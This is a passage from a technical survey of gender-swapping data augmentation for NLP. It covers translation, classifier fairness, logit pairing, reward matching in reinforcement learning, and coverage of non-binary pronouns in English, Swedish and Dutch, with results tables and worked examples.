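After training on the word-list swap, the model gave the ungrammatical phrase a higher probability than either correct one, and the gap between the correct phrases had not narrowed. Training on the converted sentences reduced that gap from 3.7 to 2.0 and made the ungrammatical phrase less likely. Hebrew was the only language in which the converted sentences damaged the model's grammar more than the word-list swap did, probably because the program made more mistakes in Hebrew.

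### When the label is itself a sentence

In machine translation, a swapped sentence can't keep its original label, because the label is a translation that also marks gender. Changing "she" to "he" in "The doctor said she was busy" means also changing the German word for "doctor" in the translation, along with every word that agrees with it.

In *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem*, Saunders and Byrne (2020) considered it infeasible to write a reliable program for this and tried a rough substitute. They used Zhao and colleagues' list to swap the gendered words in the English sentences and had their existing translation system translate the results. They then trained the system further on the original and swapped sentence pairs together.

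For comparison, they wrote 388 sentences of the form "The engineer finished her work", with a male and a female version for each of 194 occupations, and had the translations checked by hand. The table shows how often each system translated a person with the right gender in WinoMT, a set of 3,888 English test sentences that includes WinoBias.

| Further training on | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|
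| Nothing | 60.1% | 49.6% | 51.3% |
| Original sentences with gendered words | 60.7% | 53.0% | 53.6% |
| The same sentences plus swapped copies | 64.0% | 52.8% | 48.3% |
| 388 handwritten sentences | 78.3% | 68.6% | 65.7% |

The swapped copies helped a little in German, made no difference in Spanish and did harm in Hebrew. One likely reason is that the translations came from the biased system itself, so training on them reinforced its mistakes. When Saunders and Byrne gave it a sentence about a female developer, its German translation made the developer male and changed the later "she" to "he" to match.

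The handwritten sentences did much better, although they are very few and all alike. A version without any occupation from the test still reached 71.2% in German, so the improvement did not come only from learning the names of the occupations. However, general translation quality fell. German dropped from 42.7 to 40.8 on BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one.

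Saunders and Byrne avoided this loss by translating with the original system and using the retrained one only to choose between the male and female forms of the words in that translation. German accuracy was then 74.5%, and BLEU returned to 42.7. These systems are from 2020 and no longer current, but the comparison still shows that a few hundred correct pairs helped more than a large number of faulty ones.

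### Ukrainian job titles

Large language models can now do the whole conversion from a written instruction. Nahurna and Romanyshyn (2025), in *Gender Swapping as a Data Augmentation Technique*, tried this for Ukrainian, where changing a male doctor ("likar") to a female one ("likarka") also changes the form of adjectives and past-tense verbs. Official spelling rules have included guidelines for forming feminine job titles only since 2019, and older texts often use the masculine form for women. Of the 1,982 job titles in their 1,513 starting sentences, 83% were masculine and 3.8% were feminine.

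They gave each sentence to GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, with a list of the names and job titles in it, some worked examples and a few randomly chosen Ukrainian names. Sixteen native speakers reviewed the results, accepting 58.5%, correcting 37.6% and dismissing 3.9% as too complex or ambiguous. The errors included missing agreement, invented feminine forms, and changes to names or nouns that should have stayed the same.

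This error rate is far higher than the 4.4% in English, but the two figures come from different tasks. The Ukrainian model had to replace names and adjust whole sentences, and the reviewers had detailed guidelines. Newer and larger models may need fewer corrections.

Nahurna and Romanyshyn used the corrected pairs to fine-tune Aya-101, an open model with 13 billion parameters. On test sentences, it matched the reviewers' job titles 82% of the time, compared with 30% before fine-tuning and 65% for GPT-4o-mini. Ignoring names, it reproduced 64% of the sentences exactly, about the same as GPT-4o-mini's 62%. But it chose names poorly. A quarter of the female names it produced were "Natalia", and some of its names do not exist. Replacing many different male names with "Natalia" distorts the frequency of names, which Hall Maudslay and colleagues had tried to prevent by matching names.

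Nahurna and Romanyshyn then added the swapped sentences to the training data of a program that finds names, job titles and similar items in text. The share of feminine job titles it found rose from 69% to 80%, but the share of masculine ones fell from 64% to 59%. On the original test texts, which mostly contain masculine titles, the F1 score for job titles dropped from 69.6 to 66.1. On original and swapped texts together, it rose from 73.6 to 74.8. They suspect the changed mix of genders and the larger training set but have not established the cause.

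### Rewriters that learn from corrected swaps

A developer can also train a smaller model to do the rewriting, given enough pairs of original and swapped sentences. People wrote these pairs for the perturber, a rewriter by Qian and colleagues, but this is expensive. Tokpo and Calders instead produce the pairs automatically, by repairing the output of a word-list swap.

Their first system, MBCDA, begins with Wikipedia texts that Hall Maudslay and colleagues' method has swapped. One language model, ELECTRA, marks each word that looks out of place, such as "duchesses" in "The men are duchesses". Another, BART, fills the gap with a word that fits. A classifier then discards any text whose gender hasn't changed. Finally, Tokpo and Calders fine-tune BART on the remaining pairs, so that it learns to turn an original into its repaired copy. During this training, a second network guesses the gender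 of the output, and BART incurs a penalty if it is still the original one:

total loss = loss for differing from the repaired copy + loss for keeping the original gender.

Without the repairs, only 66% of the rewritten biographies changed gender, compared with 99% for the full system. The full system also corrected "himself" to "herself" and swapped names that were not on the list. But more fluent copies didn't reliably make classifiers fairer. For classifiers trained on the biographies, the full system reduced the gap between the genders in correctly recognised cases from 0.105 to 0.043, about the same as the 0.045 from the word-list swap with names. For toxic comments, the word-list swap did better, with a gap of 0.021 compared with 0.039.

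*FairFlow* (Tokpo and Calders, 2024) describes their later system, which also builds the word list itself. The user supplies a single pair, such as "she" and "he". The system trains a classifier to distinguish the two using the representations that the language model BERT gives them in context, then searches a large body of text for other words that the classifier clearly assigns to one gender. To find a word's partner, another network transforms the word's representation so that only a few of its numbers hold the gender information. The system replaces these numbers with the average for the other gender, reverses the transformation and looks up the resulting word.

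The automatic list includes "beautiful" and "handsome", which people might not think of as gendered. It also pairs "soprano" with "tenor", and "Jesus" with "Mary". The table compares the methods on biographies and online comments. Tokpo and Calders measured perplexity with the language model GPT-2. The gap is again the difference between the genders in correctly recognised cases. Lower values are better for both measures.

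| Method | Perplexity, biographies | Perplexity, comments | Gap, biographies | Gap, comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original texts | 41.0 | 69.7 | 0.133 | 0.120 |
| Word-list swap with names | 43.5 | 76.4 | 0.055 | 0.010 |
| BART trained on unrepaired swaps | 47.6 | 83.8 | 0.051 | 0.025 |
| BART trained on repaired swaps, existing list | 42.8 | 65.8 | 0.044 | 0.005 |
| BART trained on repaired swaps, automatic list | 39.9 | 64.0 | 0.057 | 0.040 |

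BART reproduced the errors in the unrepaired swaps, and its text was even less fluent than text swapped with the word list. Repairing the swaps beforehand improved both fluency and fairness. The automatic list saved the work of compiling pairs by hand but removed somewhat less bias. The differences for comments are uncertain because the test set had only about a thousand, so a gap of 0.005 amounts to roughly one comment.

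Low perplexity also doesn't prove that a swap is good. The repaired swaps were more predictable than the comments people had written, which suggests that BART had tidied up the text as well as changing the gender. The published examples from MBCDA confirm that it changes more than it should. In one, Amy, who had two bachelor's degrees, became Frank, who had a bachelor's and a master's. In another, "I couldn't read an article" became "I didn't even read an article". Swapping from a word list would not make these mistakes, because it changes only the listed words. They are also harder to notice than "Spinster of Science", because the resulting sentences read normally. If such a change affects the right answer, the copy's label will be wrong.

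Tokpo and Calders acknowledge that MBCDA still occasionally repeats the ungrammatical patterns of the word-list swaps it was trained on. They found that ChatGPT produced good swaps without any special training but sometimes left names unchanged, especially those of public figures. Keeping the names could be an advantage where facts matter, but it occasionally left a man's name with a woman's pronoun, the error Gupta and colleagues found most often in word-list swaps.

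## When the right answer changes with the gender

A gender-swapped copy can be fluent and grammatical and still have the wrong label. "My wife belongs in the kitchen" repeats an old stereotype, but "My husband belongs in the kitchen" does not. Gender swapping gives both sentences the same label, on the premises that the swap changes only the gender of the people in the text and that gender is irrelevant to the label.

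Mismatched names and broken grammar are exceptions to the first premise, and better software can reduce them. The second premise, that gender is irrelevant to the label, depends on what the label means, so software can't settle it. This premise is safe in coreference resolution, where a swap doesn't change which words refer to the same person, and fairly safe for abuse in general. It is least safe for sexism, the label that Park and colleagues copied.

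### Can a remark about men be sexist?

Researchers define sexism in different ways, and whether a label is still correct after the swap depends on the definition. *Beyond Binary Moderation*, a 2025 paper on comments by software developers, defines sexism as prejudice based on anyone's sex or gender, and misogyny as hatred of or prejudice against women. If a hateful remark about women is changed to be about men, the label "sexist" can therefore still be correct, but "misogynistic" no longer is.

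Other definitions cover only women. Kirk, Yin and colleagues (2023) published 20,000 labelled comments for a research competition, *SemEval-2023 Task 10*. According to *Attention at SemEval-2023 Task 10* (2023), an entry in that competition, sexism here means abuse or negative sentiment directed at women because of their gender. If a sexist comment mentions only women, its swapped copy is about men, so the label "sexist" no longer fits the definition. The reverse error may be worse. "Men are too emotional to lead" would count as not sexist in this dataset, so swapping it would produce an insult to women labelled "not sexist".

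Some guidelines mix the two approaches. Those for *SWSR* (2021), a Chinese collection, cover attacks on any "gender groups", but also claims that men are superior to women. They don't mention claims that women are superior to men.

The tweets in the 2018 experiment were probably labelled under a one-sided definition. Six of Waseem and Hovy's eleven criteria concern attacking, silencing, criticising or stereotyping "a minority", which evidently includes women. A stereotype about men would be unlikely to meet them. Waseem and Hovy labelled one tweet sexist because it singled out a female contestant with the words "It's not just you, Kat", while their outside reviewer saw only a comment about how hard the contestants had worked. On their reading, the contestant's gender was the reason for the label, so a copy about a male contestant should not be labelled sexist.

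Samory and colleagues explain that people disagree about sexism against men because it is usually not built into institutions, but gender roles also create expectations of men, which several psychological questionnaires count as sexism. When crowdworkers judged 764 statements from such questionnaires, the majority disagreed with the questionnaire's classification on only 21, most of which concerned either sexism against men or seemingly kind sexism towards women.

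| Original (illustration) | Swapped copy | Label of the original | Is it right for the copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| You are a friendly woman | You are a friendly man | Not sexist | Yes |
| Shut up, you stupid woman | Shut up, you stupid man | Abusive | Yes |
| I hate all women | I hate all men | Misogynistic | No |
| My wife belongs in the kitchen | My husband belongs in the kitchen | Sexist, as a stereotype | No |
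| Women are bad leaders | Men are bad leaders | Sexist | Disputed |

Wrong labels can make a collection look more balanced than it is. In the invented collection of 1,000 tweets, 125 of the 250 tweets about each gender were labelled "sexist" after the swap. Suppose half of the 120 sexist tweets about women would not be sexist if they were about men. Then 60 of the copies about men have the wrong label, and the correct share of sexist tweets is 50% for women and 26% for men. The swap closed the rest of the gap by mislabelling harmless or merely odd remarks, which the classifier then learns to flag.

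The share of wrong labels is unknown because Park and colleagues do not mention checking any of the gender-swapped copies. Their templates test for abuse in general, so they could not have exposed the problem either.

### Edits that are meant to change the label

There is some direct evidence that gender matters to the label. For their dataset, Samory and colleagues had crowdworkers change sexist messages as little as possible to make them non-sexist. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021) found in *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* that 79% of these edits added or removed a gendered word. For example, "Females should not commentate on sport" became "AI should not commentate on sport".

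This does not prove that the male version would have been harmless, because workers could remove gender, as in the example, and they seem to have done so often. When Samory and colleagues trained a simple classifier on data that included the edited messages, "people", "kid" and "person" became its strongest signs of a non-sexist message, while "man" was still a sign of a sexist one.

Researchers call such edits counterfactually augmented data, which is easy to confuse with counterfactual data augmentation. The edits reverse an example's label, whereas the gender swaps used in counterfactual data augmentation keep it. In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT on equally large training sets with and without the edits, then tested it on tweets containing gendered words. Including the edits cut the share of sexist tweets the model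 missed from 64% to 33%, but raised the share of harmless tweets it flagged from 16% to 37%. Changing a gendered word together with the label evidently encourages the model to treat the word itself as sexist. If the label stays the same, the model may instead learn to ignore gender where it matters.

### Asymmetric counterfactuals

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) introduced the term "asymmetric counterfactual" in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* for a swapped pair whose two sentences should not receive the same label. Their example is "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". People often use "gay" as an insult in internet forums but do not use "straight" that way, so only the first is likely to be toxic. Stereotypes and attacks on a vulnerable group produce similar pairs.

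One study trained convolutional networks, a type now obsolete for this task, on 160,000 Wikipedia comments to predict toxicity. The ordinary network scored "Some people are gay" at 0.98 and "Some people are straight" at 0.02. Neither sentence is toxic, so the pair is symmetric and the difference in scores is an error.

To measure such differences, Garg and colleagues used 50 identity terms from Dixon and colleagues' work. They used 35 in training and held out 12 others and three two-word terms, to see whether any improvement would carry over to words the remedies had not covered. If *f*(*x*) is the toxicity score of text *x*, and *x*′ is a version with another identity term, then

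gap(*x*) = average of |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)| over all versions *x*′.

The ordinary network scored "Some people are ..." at 0.28 with "Jewish", 0.46 with "Muslim" and 0.04 with "Christian". If the only terms were these three, plus "gay" and "straight", the gap for "Some people are gay" would be (0.96 + 0.70 + 0.52 + 0.94) / 4 = 0.78. Garg and colleagues averaged the gap over comments of at most ten words or punctuation marks, because substitutions in longer texts are more likely to produce nonsense.

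Unlike FPED, this measure needs no threshold and compares versions of the same sentence. A network can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, it might have equal error rates on real comments about two groups but still do badly when the groups are swapped within a sentence.

### Blindness, augmentation and logit pairing

Garg and colleagues compared three remedies.

Blindness replaces every identity term with the same marker. The marker shows that the text mentions some group but not which one, so the network must give the same score to all versions that differ only in their identity terms.

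Augmentation adds copies with other identity terms and the original label. It is the same method as gender swapping, applied to many groups.

Logit pairing leaves the labels alone and penalises the network for scoring two versions differently. The logit *g*(*x*) is the network's score before it is converted to a probability, so a probability of 0.98 corresponds to a logit of about 3.9 and 0.02 to about −3.9. With *J* as the usual penalty for wrong answers, training minimises

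Σ *J*(*f*(*x*), *y*) + λ Σ |*g*(*x*) − *g*(*x*′)|,

where *x*′ is one randomly chosen version of each text. For the "gay" and "straight" pair, the difference in logits is 7.8. The added penalty is therefore 0.39 at λ = 0.05 but 39 at λ = 5, far more than the 3.9 that the network incurs for calling "Some people are gay" toxic.

Pairing avoids wrong labels because it doesn't label the swapped copy. But it still assumes that both versions should get the same score, which is as mistaken for "That's so gay" as giving them the same label.

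The table shows the average gaps, measured on the 35 terms used in training except in the last column. For the bottom row, Garg and colleagues paired only the non-toxic comments.

| Method | Non-toxic comments | Toxic comments | Non-toxic templates | Non-toxic comments, held-out terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.140 | 0.241 | 0.180 | 0.091 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.090 |
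| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.155 | 0.226 | 0.087 |
| Pairing, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.165 | 0.082 | 0.078 |
| Pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.084 |
| Pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.076 |
| Pairing non-toxic comments only, λ = 1 | 0.012 | 0.029 | 0.015 | 0.095 |

Augmentation narrowed the gap on non-toxic comments by only 9%, and widened it by a quarter on non-toxic templates. Garg and colleagues do not explain the increase. The weak effect may be partly due to the number of terms. If each comment gets one copy, replacing "gay" with another word leaves out the other 33 alternatives, whereas a gender swap uses the only alternative on its list, so the result is weaker evidence against gender swapping than it looks.

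Blindness closed the gap by design, but both "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" then scored 0.61, which is too high for either sentence. With pairing at λ = 5, both scored 0.14, a much better result. None of the remedies helped much with the held-out terms, so a developer can't expect a network to generalise from the words on the list to similar words.

### What the strongest pairing lost

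Every method had an AUC between 0.962 and 0.964 on the ordinary test set. But at a fixed threshold, the networks with smaller gaps correctly classified more harmless comments that mentioned a group and missed more toxic ones.

Garg and colleagues examined these errors for pairing at λ = 5. The network trained with pairing missed 83 toxic comments with identity terms that the ordinary network had caught, and one of the researchers judged that 27 of them had asymmetric counterfactuals. Pairing also corrected 20 of the ordinary network's errors, none of which had asymmetric counterfactuals. This is what one would expect if some comments are toxic only because of the group they mention, since a network that disregards the group can't detect them.

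The other 56 missed comments need a different explanation. The ordinary network had probably caught some of them partly because they contained an identity term, much as the coreference systems had guessed correctly from stereotypes.

The losses were also uneven, so groups were less equally protected from real abuse even though swapped sentences received equal scores. The average difference between two groups in the share of toxic comments caught rose from 8.2 to 11.2 percentage points, although the corresponding difference for harmless comments fell from 8.4 to 4.1.

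### Leaving out the toxic comments

Garg and colleagues expected asymmetric pairs to be rarer among non-toxic comments, because most substitutes leave a harmless comment harmless but also make a comment harmless if it was toxic only for attacking one particular group. So they tried pairing only the non-toxic comments, so that training would never directly force a toxic comment and its harmless counterpart to score the same.

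Pairing only the non-toxic comments didn't stop the network from treating asymmetric pairs alike. At λ = 1, the gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029, even though the network had never trained on them as pairs. This happened because the training made the word vectors for identity terms more similar, and a network that represents "gay" and "straight" almost identically can hardly distinguish them in a toxic comment. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1. Between pairs of identity terms, it averaged 0.25 in the ordinary network and 0.81 after pairing the non-toxic comments at λ = 5, nearly as high as the 0.87 after pairing all comments.

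The rule also has exceptions. Garg and colleagues note that a harmless comment about "black power" can become toxic when the phrase changes to "white power".

The same restriction has a different drawback for gender swapping. Suppose the developer with the 1,000 tweets copies only the 80 harmless tweets about women and the 45 harmless ones about men.

| Tweets that mention (illustration) | No copies: sexist / all | All copied: sexist / all | Only harmless ones copied: sexist / all |
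|---|---|---|---|
| women | 120 / 200 = 60% | 125 / 250 = 50% | 120 / 245 = 49% |
| men | 5 / 50 = 10% | 125 / 250 = 50% | 5 / 130 = 4% |

No sexist tweet produces a mislabelled copy, but the gap shrinks only from 50 to 45 percentage points, so "woman" is still strong evidence of sexism. Copies of sexist tweets contribute most to balancing the data, but their labels are also the most doubtful.

### Choosing pairs by how likely the sentence is

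A later method drops individual pairs instead of a whole class. In *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021) used the language model GPT-2 to estimate how probable a sentence is with each of 77 words for social groups. They paired the original sentence only with versions that were at least as probable. The idea is that a stereotype makes a sentence more probable with its usual target. "Women lie about rape" was one of the sentences that became less probable with any other group, so the method would not pair it with "Men lie about rape".

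The filter worked better than pairing all non-hateful posts, and it matched or beat an ordinary BERT classifier. On posts from the social network Gab, the F1 score for hate speech was 73.3 with the filter, 70.0 with all non-hateful posts paired, and 73.3 for ordinary BERT. On posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, the scores were 82.0, 77.6 and 78.5, respectively.

But the probability of a sentence is only a rough guide to its label. When Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues themselves chose which of two substitutes better preserved a sentence's hatefulness and plausibility, they agreed with the model 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The rule's result also depends on which version the collection contains. If it contained "Men lie about rape", the version about women would pass the filter because it is more probable, and training would push the two scores together.

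Researchers still use this filter. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) applies it on the assumption that "Turks" is a more suitable substitute than "Germans" for "Moroccans" in a Dutch sentence telling Moroccans to go back to their country.

### Prompts sorted by whether gender should matter

A chatbot gives an answer instead of a label, but it raises the same question of whether a man and a woman who ask for the same thing should get the same answer. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, October 2026) addresses this with 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in gender (946 pairs) or race (1,636 pairs), sorted by whether the difference should affect the answer.

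| Class | Pairs | Example | Desired answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 1,737 | Cooking instructions | The same advice, in the same tone |
| Dependent | 379 | Notable female or male filmmakers | Different content |
| Agnostic | 466 | Advice before a blind date | Either approach is acceptable |

These classes correspond to labels that hold, fail or are open to dispute after a swap. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, assigned the classes under a policy written with domain experts, and Demir and colleagues acknowledge that the policy contains contestable moral judgements. A developer could sort sexist tweets in the same way, then keep the label on the swapped copy where it holds, change it where it fails, and leave the disputed tweets unswapped. People would first have to agree on a definition of sexism.

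Demir and colleagues wanted to correct a side effect of reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to a prompt and is trained to produce more like those that a second model, the reward model, scores highly. Their reward model was itself biased, giving the same answer a higher score under the male prompt than under the female one in 74% of comparisons. The male prompt's average advantage was 0.38 points for answers originally written for it, but only 0.09 for answers written for the female prompt. The reward model therefore seemed to give higher scores to answers tailored to the gender in the prompt, even when the gender was irrelevant.

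Their most successful correction uses a word-list swap, though not to add training examples. Let *x* be the female prompt and *x*′ the male one, with answers *y* and *y*′. Let *r*(*x*, *y*) be the reward for giving answer *y* to prompt *x*, and let τ swap the gendered words in an answer. The method proceeds as follows:

1. The model writes 16 answers to each prompt.
2. The program rewrites the answers to the male prompt so that they refer to a woman.
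3. The reward model scores these and the original answers to the female prompt, all under the female prompt.
4. The program does the same in the other direction under the male prompt.
5. Training pushes the two average scores under each prompt closer together, while still rewarding good answers.

In symbols, with E for the average over the model's answers, the additional quantity to minimise is

½(E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − E[*r*(*x*, τ(*y*′))])² + ½(E[*r*(*x*′, *y*′)] − E[*r*(*x*′, τ(*y*))])².

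Suppose the answers for women average 6 points under the female prompt and the rewritten answers for men average 8. The men are getting better answers by 2 points, so the first half of the formula adds ½ × 2² = 2 to the penalty. Both sets are scored under the same prompt because the reward model's scores aren't comparable across prompts. Comparing average scores also lets the model phrase the two answers differently.

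Demir and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, after fine-tuning it on prompts that did not mention people. Three other language models scored its answers to the invariant prompts on four points: whether they kept the same substance, assumed the same ability, kept the same tone, and avoided unrequested remarks about gender or race. Ordinary reinforcement learning made the answers more helpful but lowered all four scores. Reward matching made the answers about as helpful as ordinary reinforcement learning did, and it received the highest overall score of the five training methods they compared.

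One failure of a weaker method, which compared the probability of each next word, shows what the judges were looking for. When a user asked about the role of a female change-management executive, the model's answer included "Gender Expertise & Inclusion Champion", a duty it did not give the male executive.

Reward matching did not remove the bias that reinforcement learning introduced. In a separate test of yes-or-no decisions, the differences between groups still grew during training, though more slowly than without reward matching. The judges' scores are also noisy, since the three models agreed only modestly after correcting for chance.

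In another experiment, Demir and colleagues trained a model on invariant and dependent prompts together but applied reward matching only to the invariant ones. The judged quality of its answers to dependent prompts stayed close to the starting level, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it. This is more encouraging than Garg and colleagues' attempt to restrict pairing to non-toxic comments. But on multiple-choice questions where the right answer required distinguishing between groups, the model trained with reward matching got fewer right than the one trained without it, so some of the equal treatment may still have spread to cases where it was wrong.

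## Genders outside the male–female pair

Some non-binary people identify as both men and women, some as neither, and some have a gender that changes over time. In English, many go by singular "they", as in "Alex said they were tired". Others use a neopronoun, a recently coined or reclaimed form such as "xe" or "ze". A male–female swap changes none of these words, so texts about the people who use them stay as rare as before, and any link between those texts and the label a model is trained to predict remains. A test that compares only men with women can't detect this.

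### Where the two genders come in

A swap list has one column for male words and one for female words, and recent work still relies on such lists. Sobhani and Delany (2024), in *Towards Fairer NLP Models*, used one to find the texts about a man or a woman, so that a developer only has to swap those. They tested its accuracy partly on a collection of conversations labelled as being about men, women or non-binary people, but excluded the conversations about non-binary people.

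A list of pairs also requires that swapping twice restores the original, so if *c* is the swap, *c*(*c*(*x*)) = *x*. This rule can't work for three pronouns, because if "he" is paired with "she", "they" has no partner. A developer who wants all three has to give up the rule, either by replacing in a circle ("he" → "she" → "they" → "he") or by making two copies of each text.

Names raise the same problem. Hall Maudslay and colleagues matched first names using records with counts only for boys and girls, and they admit that their pairing imposes a binary.

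Finally, the FPED that Park and colleagues used covers only men and women. As an illustration, suppose a classifier flags 10% of harmless sentences about men, 10% of those about women and 60% of those about non-binary people. With two groups, its FPED is 0. With three groups of equal size, the overall rate is 26.7%, which gives

FPED = |26.7 − 10| + |26.7 − 10| + |26.7 − 60| = 66.7 percentage points, or 0.67.

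For years, hardly anyone ran the three-group version on abuse detectors. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, says the study of non-binary gender bias is "missing from the toxicity literature". It names only one dataset with more inclusive labels for the gender of the people targeted, which comes from Google's Jigsaw unit.

### One sentence rewritten with "they"

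Adding "they" to the swap list can remove a good deal of information from a sentence. For example, replacing every gendered word in "She said her brother lost his keys" gives the grammatical but less informative "They said their sibling lost their keys".

The verbs here stay the same only because they are in the past tense. When "She says her brother has lost his keys" becomes "They say their sibling has lost their keys", "says" changes to agree with "they", while "has" still agrees with "sibling". The program must therefore find the subject of every verb, which a word list can't do.

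The "they" in "They said" could also refer to several people, such as two sisters talking about their brother. Plural "they" is far more common than singular "they" in most texts, so a model may treat the new sentence as another example of the plural and learn nothing about the singular.

The rewrite also makes the two people harder to tell apart. In the original, "his" shows that the keys are not the speaker's, but "their keys" in the rewritten sentence could belong to either person. In a training example for coreference resolution, the copied label would still link the keys to the sibling, but the sentence would give the model no evidence for that link. Changing only the speaker's pronouns avoids this ("They said their brother lost his keys"), but the program then has to identify which words refer to the same person, which is coreference resolution itself. A neopronoun is less ambiguous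 than "they". In "Xe said xyr brother lost his keys", there is clearly one speaker, and the keys are clearly the brother's.

"Brother" has the neutral counterpart "sibling", but "uncle" and "niece" have none in common use. Other languages have more such gaps. Dutch, for example, has no everyday word for "sibling" or "cousin" (van Boven, Du and Nguyen, 2024, *Transforming Dutch*). The Dutch word "vrouw" means both "woman" and "wife", and their program replaces it with the word for "person". In one text about a man who finds his wife again, this changes "his wife" to "his person".

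Converting a gendered sentence to a neutral one also can't be uniquely reversed. "They said their sibling lost their keys" could come from a sentence with "she" or "he", "brother" or "sister", and "his keys" or "her keys". A program given only the neutral version can't determine which of these eight possible sentences was the original.

### Three aims that need different data

People who want NLP systems to handle more than two genders may have any of three aims, and data that serves one aim may not help with another.

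| Aim | Example of a failure | Data that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Processing "they" and neopronouns correctly | A program "corrects" "Alex lost their keys" to "Alex lost his keys" | Texts with these pronouns in every grammatical role |
| Treating the people who use them equally | A classifier flags "I am non-binary" as abusive | Real texts by and about non-binary people, labelled individually |
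| Neutral wording for everyone | A program writes "fireman" for someone whose gender is unknown | Pairs of gendered and neutral sentences |

The aims can even conflict. A program that changes every "he" and "she" to "they" produces neutral text but removes the pronoun of a woman who wants to be called "she". If it also changes "fireman" to "firefighter", its output never contains a sentence like "The fireman said they were tired", although some people who use "they" also use gendered nouns.

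In *Gender-Inclusive Grammatical Error Correction through Augmentation*, Lund, Omelianchuk and Samokhin (2023) changed pronouns but kept gendered nouns, because the system they examined seemed particularly likely to "correct" singular "they" when the sentence contained such a noun. They caution against running their rewriting program on text that users will see, because it could misgender people.

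### Grammar correction

Lund and colleagues at the writing-assistant company Grammarly studied programs that correct grammatical errors. Such a program can do worse on sentences with singular "they". More offensively, it may change "I asked Alex their phone number" to "his phone number", or "They are a linguist" to "They are linguists".

To create training examples, their program replaces "he" or "she" with "they" only when the pronoun refers to a clearly singular noun or name in the same text, so that the new "they" doesn't look like a plural. It then adjusts the verbs and uses "themself" instead of "themselves". Each example pairs an incorrect sentence with its correction, so the program makes matching changes in both and discards pairs where it can't.

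Lund and colleagues further trained GECToR, a correction system, on 2.2 million sentences, with or without 50,000 swapped ones. They ran each version ten times and tested it on 195 sentences, in their original form and with singular "they". The scores are F0.5, which resembles F1 but penalises wrong corrections more than missed errors. The last column counts sentences in which the system turned "they" into a gendered pronoun, made the person plural, or changed "themself" to "themselves".

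| Training sentences | Original test sentences | With singular "they" | Gap | Biased corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 56.3 | 50.5 | 5.9 | 32 |
| With male–female swaps | 55.8 | 50.3 | 5.4 | 34 |
| With singular-"they" swaps | 55.7 | 54.3 | 1.4 | 8 |
| With both kinds of swap | 56.3 | 54.9 | 1.5 | 7 |

The ordinary gender swap made almost no difference to results on singular "they", while the singular-"they" swap removed about three quarters of the gap. Overall performance on the full test set did not change significantly. The singular-"they" swap required no newly written text, but the test somewhat favoured it because the same program produced both the training examples and the test sentences. Lund and colleagues reviewed the test sentences by hand. They did not test neopronouns.

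### A Swedish pronoun and 227 sentences

Swedish has a neutral pronoun, "hen", which entered the Swedish Academy's glossary in 2015. Björklund and Devinney (2023), in *Computer, enhence*, tested a common part-of-speech tagger, a program that labels each word as a noun, verb, pronoun and so on. It never labelled "hen" as a pronoun, though it labelled the words for "he" and "she" correctly every time. Its training texts date from the 1990s and do not contain "hen".

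Björklund and Devinney replaced "he" and "she" with "hen" in 11,370 sentences from those texts. This is easier than using "they" in English, since "hen" is clearly singular and no other word has to agree with it. The one problem was the phrase "she or he", which became "hen or hen". They corrected such cases by hand, fewer than 50 in all.

The tagger also has a built-in vocabulary, so retraining alone would not have made it recognise the pronoun "hen". Adding the word to the vocabulary raised accuracy on it from 0% to 89%. Adding 227 swapped sentences to the training data as well raised this to 100%, and larger sets of up to 9,096 sentences brought no further gain. Accuracy on ordinary text fell from 97.9% to 97.7%.

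This gain needed swapped sentences and an edit to the vocabulary, but no new texts. The edit produced most of the gain, and also most of the improvement in a second program that uses the tags to work out the grammatical role of each word. That program labelled the role of "hen" correctly 81% of the time at first, 88% after the edit and 89% after training on the 227 sentences.

### Dutch pronouns old and new

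Coreference resolution is harder than tagging because the system has to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Dutch non-binary people mostly use "hen", which is also the plural "them", or "die", which also means "that" or "who". Van Boven and colleagues found neither word used as a singular personal pronoun in their training collection of 861 documents.

Researchers measured the share of pronouns for which a system found at least one correct earlier mention of the same person. They made a version of the same test texts for each pronoun, replacing names with codes and gendered nouns with neutral ones. They then trained the system further on documents in which they had replaced every "he" and "she" with one of the Dutch gender-neutral pronouns "hen" or "die", using the same one throughout each document. For comparison, they also tried replacing the pronouns with markers for subject, object and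 possessive, hoping the system would learn to treat any word in those positions as a pronoun.

| System | "He" | "She" | "Hen" | "Die" | Neopronouns absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.4% | 86.7% | 75.9% | 57.5% | 46.7% |
| Further training with markers | 89.3% | 88.8% | 72.9% | 57.2% | 49.6% |
| Further training with "hen" and "die" | 90.5% | 90.6% | 90.2% | 89.6% | 53.4% |

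Training on the actual pronouns closed the gap almost completely, and the markers did not help. Scores for "he" and "she" rose slightly even though the further training left these pronouns out, perhaps because the system had adapted to texts with codes for names. This may also explain a few points of the gains for "hen" and "die", but hardly the 32 points by which "die" improved.

Seven swapped documents raised the score for "die" by about 13 points and for "hen" by six. The improvement did not carry over to other pronouns, much as Garg and colleagues' remedies for toxicity did not carry over to identity terms outside their list, so each neopronoun needed its own documents. Three documents per pronoun raised the average score for six neopronouns from 49.7% to 67.3%, and 15 raised it to 84.5%. Their starting scores varied widely. "Zhij", a blend of the Dutch words for "he" and "she", began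 at 84.6%, while "zem", which resembles no familiar pronoun, began at 35.7%.

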